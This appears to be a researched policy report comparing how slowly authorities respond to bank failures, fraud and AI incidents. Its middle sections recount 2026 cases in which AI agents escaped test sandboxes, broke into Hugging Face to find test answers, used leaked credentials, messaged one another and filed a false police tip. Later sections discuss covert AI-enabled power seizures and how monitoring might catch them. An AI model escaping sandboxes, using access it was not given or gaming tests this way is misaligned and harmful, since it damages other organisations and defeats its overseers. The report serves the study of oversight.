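Some of the recent changes address that hesitation. Examination teams must now report every month to the heads of supervision on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. In October 2026, the Federal Reserve announced that it would reorganise supervision into five regions, each with one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). If these leaders can approve a downgrade without first building a consensus, the decision lag should shrink.

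Other changes could make supervision slower or weaker. Bowman has moved to cut the Board's supervision division by about 30%. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve changed its ratings for large bank holding companies so that a firm with one mildly deficient rating out of three still counts as "well managed". SVB's parent company had that combination of ratings in August 2022. On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve made final a change to its stress tests. It will average the two latest annual results when it sets a bank's capital buffer, which should make requirements steadier but slower to reflect a sudden deterioration.

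The Federal Reserve also plans to raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, and to adjust its thresholds every five years for inflation and economic growth. A bank growing as fast as SVB did could again spend longer under the lighter standards.

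## The AI agent break-ins of 2026: how long companies and governments took

Examiners wrote to Silicon Valley Bank about its weaknesses for years before it failed, but no American regulator routinely inspects the research systems of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. In 2026, AI agents from all four companies entered other organisations' computers without permission. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. Public authorities made their first known demand on 4 August.

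### How the agents got out

Developers test how well a new model can hack so that they know what safeguards it needs. They run these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and turn off some of the model's safeguards to see what it can do. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a program they could reach from the sandbox. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in to look for them. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. Agents in separate tests also left one another messages, so one agent's discoveries helped the rest.

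Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

The other developers' cases were simpler. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Meta blamed a configuration mistake that gave one of its models internet access during a hacking test. Google's model got into three companies using passwords it had guessed or found in public. The failures were partly connected, because the security start-up Irregular ran the tests for both developers and its spokesperson linked Meta's case to a problem Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

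Some incidents involved government systems. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in October 2026.

### When companies and officials found out

| Incident | Event | Company recognises it | Public disclosure | First known state act |
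|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July, with precursors from 8 May | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 4 August: 15 state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Australian portal | 18 June | By September | September, by the prime minister | September: the prime minister raises it with OpenAI |
| Google: three companies | May | By September | September | None known |
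| Anthropic: three organisations | Before 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July | October: the European Commission requests information |
| Meta: one company | Before August | By August | August | None known |
| Anthropic: Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | 9 October | October: police criticise the delay |

Outsiders brought several of these incidents to light. Google disclosed its cases only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them, at least 93 days after they happened. Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, announced the portal incident at least 75 days after it happened, following a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website.

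Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did. It could tell that an AI agent was responsible, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) did not identify the agent's developer. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared the stolen credentials each had found and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

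This report treats OpenAI's statement of 21 July as governments' first warning, because Hugging Face's post did not identify the company at fault and earlier signs were known only inside OpenAI. If the attorneys general's letter counts as recognition, the recognition lag was 14 days. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August, 34 days after the statement (Otto, 2026). The letter and the subpoena sought information but did not require OpenAI to stop or change anything.

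By early December, more than four months after the disclosure, no authority was known to have ordered any of the four developers to restrict its training or testing. Authorities may have acted without the public knowing, since a criminal investigation could remain secret for months. The FBI declined to comment two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

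### What OpenAI noticed before July

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several chances to stop the agents earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the shared messages, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test but advise that the test can continue |
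| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the program they had broken into, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the intrusion |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

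Agents had already used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May. On 13 May, an agent looking for a file used a Hugging Face user's login token that was already exposed online. On 26 May, agents used six such tokens to create a repository on the site, and one agent set up a web relay there. OpenAI has no evidence connecting these incidents to the July intrusion. The internal team may have seen only the messages and the internet access, which would have given it less reason to expect a break-in. The handling of the June alert is harder to excuse, because two weeks before the intrusion staff had already worked out that the agents were exchanging messages and using the program to get at other parts of the network. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how significant the messages were. The FAA had a similar problem in 2018, when its head of safety was unfamiliar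 with the details of the agency's crash-risk analysis.

OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Outsiders know about those signals mainly from OpenAI. The company commissioned a separate analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report therefore does not explain why staff let the tests continue in June.

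### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central way to track and stop models across the company's research computers. If the system fails, the models' output also stops.

This execution lag is impressively short, but execution accounted for little of the delay before July's shutdown. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took 60 days to get from the late-May observations to the full shutdown of the research model. The first 55 passed before it connected its agents to the intrusion, and it spent the remaining five shutting the model down. (It found and stopped another version from the same family on 29 July.) A 35-second switch would have cut the total to about 55 days. It would have made no difference on 27 June, because the staff on call saw no need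 to stop the test.

Another of OpenAI's changes is more relevant to the delay. Staff will now get an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and work will pause automatically if the problem isn't resolved. As with Friedman's automatic rules, no one has to decide to stop. But whether work pauses depends on what counts as resolved. In June, staff investigated the alert and concluded that the test could continue, so under the new system they might have marked the problem as resolved.

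### What a government could order, and how fast

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the means to slow, suspend or shut down a model, according to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026). The secretary of homeland security, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order the shutdown of any system judged capable of "catastrophic harm". Companies would have to report incidents and preserve records.

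If it worked as intended, the bill would shorten all three lags. Incident reports would help officials recognise a problem, the order would need the agreement of far fewer people than an act of Congress, and the company would already have a working switch. Three officials could plausibly decide within hours, as the FAA did in January 2024. But the bill had not become law by early December, and even if it passed, the response could still be slow. A developer could ask a court to block the order, as TikTok did, or the administration could decline to issue one. The company would also still have to operate the switch.

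The White House chose a voluntary accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The deadline for hiring auditors falls 163 days after OpenAI's disclosure. Auditors might spot a problem like June's if they can see the research systems and report to someone outside the company, although Enron's auditor had access and still did not stop the fraud. The accord gives the government no power to halt a model.

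Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can investigate developers, fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. These enforcement powers began on 2 August, after the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, at least 60 days later. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

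It is less clear whether the law covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have disputed its reach. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, it will have strong powers over models that companies sell but weak ones over models they use only internally. In any case, withdrawing a model from the market would not have stopped OpenAI's research model, which was never on sale.

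### Reporting deadlines that start too late

Several laws require developers to tell the authorities about serious incidents, but each starts counting when the company knows what has happened.

| Rule | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
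| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer learns that its model was involved |

OpenAI would have met all three deadlines in the Hugging Face case by sending officials the statement it published on 21 July, one day after it connected its agents to the intrusion. None of the deadlines would have affected the 55 days before that.

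The delays in the Australian and Google cases were many times longer than any of these deadlines. But they would break such a rule only if the company had known about the incident for most of that time, and an authority would need the company's internal records to establish that. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", but the time Anthropic took to detect the tip would not count under any of these rules.

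The definitions also leave gaps. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it did not have to report the incident. In Europe, the reporting rules may not apply to the research model that carried out most of the intrusion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

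Companies also have their own definitions of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company handles models covered by the new laws, says that its older Preparedness Framework may define the term differently, so an incident could count as grave under one document and not the other.

A deadline that ran from the event would give developers a reason to search harder for incidents, but it would also punish a company that had searched diligently and missed one. Requiring developers to report serious near misses, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, seems fairer. Officials could then have heard about OpenAI's agents in late May or June, although they would also have received many reports of trivial faults.

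### Whether small harm explains the slow response

Officials can reply that nothing in these incidents called for an emergency order. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but it found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts. The Australian portal held only aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. The false tip was marked as spam. OpenAI reported that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT, so tests with the safeguards off exaggerate the danger from the products people use.

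The companies also stopped some work without being ordered to. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company's new monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again from 20 September to 1 October, after finding that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways. It also delayed the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of unauthorised behaviour. A regulator has less reason to intervene when it sees a company accept such delays and expense.

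These pauses were voluntary, though, and Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" if a model reaches a critical level of risk before the company has specified adequate safeguards. Some safety experts thought the July models might already have reached that level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached it, much as SVB chose the assumptions for its own risk tests.

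The decision lag may not be typical, because the incidents did little harm. Officials who took months over stolen test answers might take hours over an attack on a hospital or a power grid, and the American rescues of 2008 show how quickly they can decide when they fear immediate damage. But the small harm does not explain why officials learned of the incidents so late. The Australian government might have learned just as late if the agent had copied private medical records, unless the theft had a visible effect. At Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems, and the damage stayed small partly because they were looking for answers to a test.

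The response was also faster because the company cooperated. OpenAI's managers wanted to stop the agents once they understood what was happening, and they told the public the next day. Insiders using the agents to seize power would have no reason to report them or to use the 35-second switch.

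## Market prices as triggers for state action

People who used a company's AI agents to seize power would not report themselves, so officials would have to learn of the attempt some other way. In several earlier crises, officials learned of the problem partly from market signals, such as a firm's share price or the cost of insuring its debt.

A falling price usually puts pressure on officials in stages. Traders lose money, journalists report the losses, and customers and lenders who read the reports withdraw their money. Once withdrawals threaten to use up the firm's cash, officials have a deadline. Enron's shares fell by about 70% between early January and the end of September 2001, a month before the SEC made its inquiry formal. *A New Capital Regulation for Large Financial Institutions* (Hart and Zingales, 2011) reports that the cost of insuring $10,000 of Bear Stearns' debt for a year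 rose from $224 at the end of 2007 to $1,264 on 14 March 2008, the day the Federal Reserve lent to the firm. FTX's token fell by 72% on the day the exchange stopped paying customers, two days before the Bahamas froze its assets.

Market prices are public, so officials can see them without a subpoena and would find it hard to claim later that they were unaware of them. But traders can react to a problem only after somebody has discovered it.

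### Who detects fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who makes such discoveries. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed in the United States between 1996 and 2004 and kept those against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, excluding cases that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 frauds, which are only alleged because nearly all such cases end in a settlement without an admission of guilt. They read about 800 news articles on each one to find out who first exposed the problem. In Enron's case, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which had published Weil's article, and not Sherron Watkins.

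In 64 cases, the company's board or managers revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who revealed the other 152, based on the paper's figures and the fuller list in Business Ethics' *Who detects corporate fraud* (2010).

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | 14% |
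| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Clients or competitors | 5% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Industry regulators found almost twice as many frauds as the SEC, although finding fraud was not their main job. They can demand documents for other purposes, and those documents sometimes reveal fraud. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%. The study could not include frauds that nobody discovered or that companies stopped before the public heard of them.

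Share prices in the study fell on average by about 20% relative to the market in the two days around each revelation, with little unusual movement in the two weeks before. An automatic rule based on share prices would therefore usually have triggered only once the news was public.

Short sellers may provide an earlier signal. A short seller borrows a share, sells it for, say, $100 and hopes to buy it back later for $60, keeping the $40 difference. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) found that when companies had misrepresented their accounts, unusual short selling rose steadily in the 19 months before the public found out, especially if the misconduct was severe. Misconduct also tended to be discovered faster when there was more short selling. But the study's evidence comes from companies that turned out to be dishonest. An official watching the whole market would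 also see heavy short selling in honest companies that were doing badly.

### A rule based on the cost of insuring debt

Hart and Zingales wanted a market signal that would oblige regulators to act. They chose the price of credit default swaps, contracts that pay a lender if a borrower defaults. A share price can hide the danger of default because it also reflects the chance of great success. Suppose a company has a 90% chance of becoming worthless and a 10% chance of being worth $1,000 a share. Its shares are worth about $100, the same as those of a company certain to be worth $100 a share, but insuring its debt would cost much more.

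Under the proposal, a large financial firm would have to keep the price of this insurance below a threshold, for instance an average over the previous month of $100 a year per $10,000 of debt. If the price rose above the threshold, the firm could sell new shares to reassure investors. If that didn't bring the price down, the regulator would have to examine whether the firm's debts were really at risk. If it found them safe, it would have to invest public money in the firm, which should discourage it from declaring a risky firm safe. If it found them at risk, it would put the firm into a form of receivership, a legal process in which an authority takes control of a failed firm and settles its affairs. Shareholders would lose everything and long-term lenders would lose at least 20%, but depositors would get all their money.

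Hart and Zingales tested the threshold on seven firms that failed or needed a rescue in 2008. The table shows the average price over a month, per $10,000 of debt.

| Firm | Nine months before | Six months before |
|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns | $10 | $121 |
| Lehman Brothers | $106 | $288 |
| Washington Mutual | $430 | $957 |
| Wachovia | $45 | $176 |
| Merrill Lynch | $177 | $282 |
| AIG | $70 | $234 |
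| Citigroup | $44 | $162 |

All seven were above $100 six months before they failed, and three were above it nine months before. Washington Mutual's insurance cost $422 at the end of 2007. If lenders expected to lose 40% of their money in a default, that price implied a yearly chance of default of about

0.0422 / 0.4 ≈ 10.6%,

close to the 10% that Hart and Zingales give. By March 2008, they put the chance at 30%, but regulators did not take over the bank until 25 September.

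This threshold would have produced few false alarms. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan would have crossed it only in the panic after Lehman's bankruptcy. Morgan Stanley would have crossed it in November 2007 and Goldman Sachs in February 2008, and both arguably needed more capital by then. A $40 threshold would have given an earlier warning, but Wells Fargo would also have crossed it in November 2007.

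The results make the rule look somewhat better than it is, because Hart and Zingales chose the threshold after seeing which firms failed. Market prices also showed no sign of trouble until the summer of 2007, long after the worst loans had been made. Still, the rule would have given regulators months to deal with firms that they eventually rescued in days, whereas SVB's capital ratio gave no warning.

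### When traders expect the state to act

A price becomes harder to interpret when traders expect officials to respond to it. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) analysed this problem mathematically in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*.

Suppose the state adds 20 to the value of any firm worth less than 50. Traders know that one firm is worth 45 and expect the state to help it, so they pay 65. They also pay 65 for a sound firm that is worth 65 without help. An official who sees only the price cannot tell which firm needs the money. The same problem arises at every price from 50 up to 70.

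A fixed policy of leaving firms alone when their price is 65 does not help. The failing firm would then be worth only 45, and its price would drop to 45. Officials would step in at that price, which would make the firm worth 65 again. No price for this firm is consistent with how officials would respond to it.

Fannie Mae's shares nearly doubled in a week in July 2008, from $7.07 to $14.13, because investors hoped for a rescue, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine. Anyone looking only at the price would have thought the company was recovering.

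Officials can solve the problem if they have good information of their own. An examiner whose estimates are always off by less than 10 can tell the firm worth 45 from the firm worth 65, because the first estimate will fall below 55 and the second above it. If the errors are only slightly smaller than 10, officials might still help some firms that don't need it. Bond and colleagues also suggest comparing the prices of a firm's shares and its debt, publishing what officials know, and setting up a market where people bet on whether the state will act. Prices therefore work best as a supplement to inspection, which makes them hard to apply to AI developers, because no American regulator routinely inspects their research systems.

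Governments that rely on prices can also change how people trade. In *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, Bond and Goldstein (2009) argue that speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know if the state will act on the resulting price. *Market Based Mechanisms* (2021) warns that traders might manipulate a price that determines policy.

The ambiguity disappears when the state's action hurts investors in a failing firm. If the state took 20 from any firm worth less than 50, failing firms would trade below 30 and sound ones at 50 or more. Hart and Zingales applied the same principle by making long-term lenders lose money in every takeover, so that insurance on the firm's debt would stay expensive even if traders expected the state to step in. When officials rescued Bear Stearns in 2008, they instead protected its lenders from losses, and by 29 September,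 six months later, insuring its debt cost only $118.

### Why a covert seizure of power might not lower any price

A share price falls when investors expect to lose money, and insurance on debt becomes expensive when lenders expect a default. During the covert phase of an AI-enabled seizure of power, nobody outside the company would see a loss. Citizens and officials would be in danger, but they would not trade on that danger because they would not know about it. Customers would have no reason to withdraw anything, so no deadline would force the state to decide. A private company would also have no public share price.

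The company's growing power might instead make it more valuable. Better models would attract customers, and influence over the government could bring contracts or protection from competitors. An official waiting for the price to fall would then see it rise. Some investors who knew about a plan to seize power might sell, fearing that the state would seize the company if the attempt failed, or that the new rulers would ignore shareholders' rights if it succeeded. But the organisers would take care to hide the plan from them. Short sellers look for clues in financial reports, and such a plan need not involve false accounts. The build-up that Karpoff and Lou measured lasted 19 months, whereas the attempt might take weeks.

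Even if traders suspected something, the price could mislead officials. Suppose the state takes 40 from any company whose dangerous power makes it worth more than 100. Traders who expect this will pay 80 for a dangerous company worth 120, the same as for a harmless one worth 80. In Bond and colleagues' model, restraint makes prices easier to interpret because the state restrains weak firms, but restraining strong firms, as it would here, would bring the ambiguity back.

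### What listed AI companies have to tell investors

More AI developers now have public share prices. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). In June, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a possible listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were already listed.

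The filings do show who is formally in charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as showing that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely and, with the employees' support, overrule the trust that is supposed to hold the company to its public mission. Mowshowitz also describes AI that improves itself as the core of the business plan, and estimates the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Knowing who controls the company and what it plans to do would help an official work out in advance whose conduct to watch.

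The filing is much less useful for detecting an attempt in progress. It contains 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026). One is that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. This statement would not count as a first warning, because it identifies no particular fault that officials could investigate. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the document contains little about the risks to people other than investors. This is hardly surprising, since securities law is concerned with what investors need to know.

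Investors had all these warnings before trading began, but the shares still opened 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Investors may have judged the risk small, or thought that no share price could sensibly account for human extinction. In either case, a high price is not evidence that the company is safe.

Financial reports also arrive too late for an attempt to seize power that lasts weeks. Anthropic's first public filing came 26 days after the end of the third quarter and did not include full results for that quarter, a delay Mowshowitz considered normal. The SEC requires companies to report certain major events within days, but it relies on managers, who might be organising the attempt, to report them.

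### Reports from employees

Employees are probably the best substitute for a market price, because some of them would see an attempt to seize power at work. They revealed more frauds than any other group in the study by Dyck and colleagues, but in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. In 45% of the employee cases, the whistleblower did not come forward by name.

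The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected employees who reported fraud, but the study found no evidence that this had any effect. The sample ended in 2004, so the protection had little time to work. Rewards did better. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for several industry characteristics.

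If a company tried to seize power, there would be no recovered money to share with whistleblowers. The state could promise a fixed reward instead, but an employee would have to believe that the state would survive to pay it. Immunity from prosecution might be more persuasive, especially for someone who had already taken part. Many whistleblowers in the study came forward mainly to avoid liability for the fraud.

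California's frontier AI law protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. An engineer who noticed that a senior manager had given unexplained orders to thousands of AI agents might not qualify. Employees also have money at stake. Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *An important barometer for investors' AI appetite*), so most of their holdings still depended on the company's success.

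The larger weakness is that AI could reduce the number of people who know about a company's misconduct. Enron's managers needed accountants and lawyers to carry out their deals, and FTX's managers needed programmers to change its code. If AI agents did that work, there might be no employee able to report it.

### Computing records and inspections

A secret project would still need computing power. Developers and the cloud companies that rent machines to them keep records of how much each user consumes, and an unexplained increase could serve as a trigger. But the threshold would be hard to choose. Suppose a developer can run ten million agents at once, and ordinary demand varies by 5% from day to day. A group that diverted 1% of the capacity would have 100,000 agents, and the normal variation would hide the diversion. An alarm sensitive enough to catch it would go off almost every day.

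Recording who instructed the agents and why would help, but only the developer has that information. Somebody must also be willing to act on an alarm. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised one in June 2026, and the staff who investigated it let the test continue.

For these reasons, disclosure to an authority that can verify it seems more promising than disclosure to investors. Developers could be required to report who can command their most capable models, which safeguards those people can switch off, and how much computing power goes to internal projects. Inspectors could check these reports against the computing records. Mowshowitz says Anthropic intends to accept evaluators embedded in the company, although it wants other measures to apply to the whole industry.

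The fraud study gives some reason to think inspection would work. Industry regulators found many frauds while looking for something else, and auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after a new standard in 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Enron's collapse had also made auditors more nervous, so the standard may not explain the whole increase. Half of the auditors who revealed a client's fraud lost that client within the year, compared with about 15% of those who audited a fraudulent company and did not reveal the fraud. An evaluator whom the developer can dismiss would have the same reason to stay quiet.

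## Political connections and delayed enforcement

An inspector who finds misconduct still needs senior officials to act on it, and those officials answer to politicians whom the company may know well. Companies build political connections by donating to election campaigns, hiring former officials and lobbying, most of which is legal. American companies with these connections tend to face fewer penalties, but it is much harder to show that the connections are the reason.

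### How connections could slow a regulator

Legislators can question an agency's leaders in public or ask about a case in private, and some have a personal reason to do so. *Politician careers and SEC enforcement against financial misconduct* (Mehta and Zhao, 2020) found that members of the congressional committees that oversee the SEC were 31% more likely to lose re-election after the SEC took action against a local company. Companies in these members' districts were less likely to face SEC enforcement, and paid smaller penalties when they did. The SEC also seemed to time its announcements around the members' elections.

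Any political pressure may never reach the investigators. Jospin (2025), in *Securities and Exchange Commission must be independent, not beholden to Trump*, recalled no pressure from any politician while running the SEC's Atlanta office. Jospin thought this had changed by September 2025, when the SEC dropped civil cases against three convicted felons to whom President Trump had already granted clemency.

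Congress also controls the SEC's budget, and the SEC works slowly when it has too few lawyers. Fulmer, Knill and Yu (2023), in *Negation of Sanctions*, examined executives whom the government had penalised or prosecuted for fraud. On average, the SEC filed its complaint 3.44 years after the fraud ended and took another 1.39 years to resolve the case. When the executives and their firms had donated more to politicians, cases took longer and the enforcement agencies had fewer resources per case. Delay helps the accused because the SEC often closes old cases with a reduced penalty or none. Among executives who faced criminal prosecution, each extra $10,000 a year in donations was associated with 89 fewer days in prison.

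One executive's donations can hardly change a federal budget, so the link between political connections and an agency's resources calls for more caution than the link with penalties. The government itself can make larger cuts. The SEC had about 4,200 employees in May 2025, down from about 5,000 a year earlier, according to remarks by its chairman cited in Revolving Door Project's *Securities and Exchange Commission Agency Breakdown* (2026).

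Officials may also go easy on companies that could later hire them. Some federal employees face restrictions on their next job once their salary passes a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used payroll data on 22 million employees and found that unusually many earned just below the threshold, apparently to avoid the restrictions. But abolishing the restrictions would make regulators only about 3% more lenient, according to a summary of the study by Drexel University's LeBow College of Business.

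Ambition can also make officials stricter. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who moved between government and industry enforced the rules more strictly than their colleagues, perhaps to show future employers how capable they were. A law review article, *Revolving Door*, cites similar evidence about SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) concludes that the effect depends on the agency and the new job. The revolving door has the weakest support of the possible causes of regulatory delay.

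A company can also win favourable rules in advance. If the law exempts its business, it doesn't need officials to ignore violations or politicians to delay investigations.

### Enron's exemptions and its friends in government

Enron used this approach successfully. In January 1993, the CFTC, then chaired by Wendy Gramm, moved to exempt many energy derivatives from its oversight, as Enron and other energy companies had asked. Gramm left the agency that month and joined Enron's board within weeks. In December 2000, Congress also exempted much electronic energy trading, including trading on Enron's website. Gramm's husband, Senator Phil Gramm, was a leading supporter of that law.

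*Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2008) cites a count by the Center for Public Integrity, according to which Enron had spent more than $5 million on lobbyists since 1997 and won favourable treatment from federal and state authorities 49 times. We can't tell from this count which decisions would have gone Enron's way without the lobbying.

Because of the exemptions, the CFTC did not routinely supervise Enron's main business. The exemptions probably did less to hide the fraud itself, which lay largely in Enron's accounts and partnerships. The SEC was responsible for overseeing those, and it had failed to read three years of Enron's annual reports, more because of its workload than because of Enron's political connections.

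Enron's political friends were also little help in the crisis. In the autumn of 2001, its chairman, Kenneth Lay, called the treasury and commerce secretaries about the company's troubles. Neither intervened, although Lay had been a major donor to President Bush. Helping Enron by then would have been politically dangerous, whereas few voters had noticed when officials granted the exemptions.

### How large the effect might be

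The published version of the lobbying study, Yu and Yu (2011), reports that frauds at companies that lobbied stayed hidden 117 days longer on average than frauds at companies that didn't. The 2008 version covers 205 large frauds from an early version of Dyck and colleagues' list. Detection took 711 days at companies that lobbied and 594 at the others. If lobbying made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The gap grew to about 300 days when Yu and Yu compared companies of similar size and valuation in the same industry.

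Regulators exposed 12% of the frauds at companies that lobbied and 19% of those at other companies, a relative difference of 38% before rounding. But they exposed only 34 of the 205 frauds, so a few cases could change that result considerably.

Political connections may also help a company after a regulator has found the problem. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that companies with long-term connections were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid lower penalties.

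The effect on banks looks similar. Thomas Lambert studied severe enforcement actions by the three federal bank regulators. His draft, Lambert (2015), *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, used data from 1999 to 2012. In the final version, lobbying reduced the probability of such an action by 44.7%, and each additional year of lobbying experience reduced it by 11.4%, according to his summary, Cato Institute's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*.

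Political connections also seem to help firms get rescue money. *The Politics of Government Investment* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) studied 537 listed financial firms that could apply for the capital injections of 2008 and 2009. A firm was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be approved if one of its directors had worked at the Treasury or a bank regulator, and 6.3 points more likely if its headquarters was in the district of a House member on a key finance committee. An increase of one standard deviation in lobbying spending raised the likelihood of approval by 7.6 points, and the same increase in campaign donations raised it by 5.0.

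### Whether the connections are the cause

Companies that lobby are usually larger and more complicated than those that don't, which could produce these results even if lobbying achieved nothing. Suppose that fraud takes 800 days to discover at a large company and 500 at a small one, whether or not it lobbies. There are 100 of each, and 80 of the large companies lobby but only 20 of the small ones. The average for companies that lobby is

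(80 × 800 + 20 × 500) / 100 = 740 days,

against 560 for the others. The 180-day gap comes entirely from size.

Yu and Yu adjusted for company size, so size does not explain their result. But they could not adjust for everything, and they counted a company as lobbying if it lobbied at any time in the period, possibly even after its fraud came out. They also could not include undiscovered frauds.

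Companies may also lobby because they are in trouble. Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* found that companies raised their lobbying spending by about 32% when the SEC investigated them. This makes the simple comparisons less reliable, but they don't necessarily exaggerate the benefit of lobbying. If guilty companies lobby more, companies that lobby should face more enforcement.

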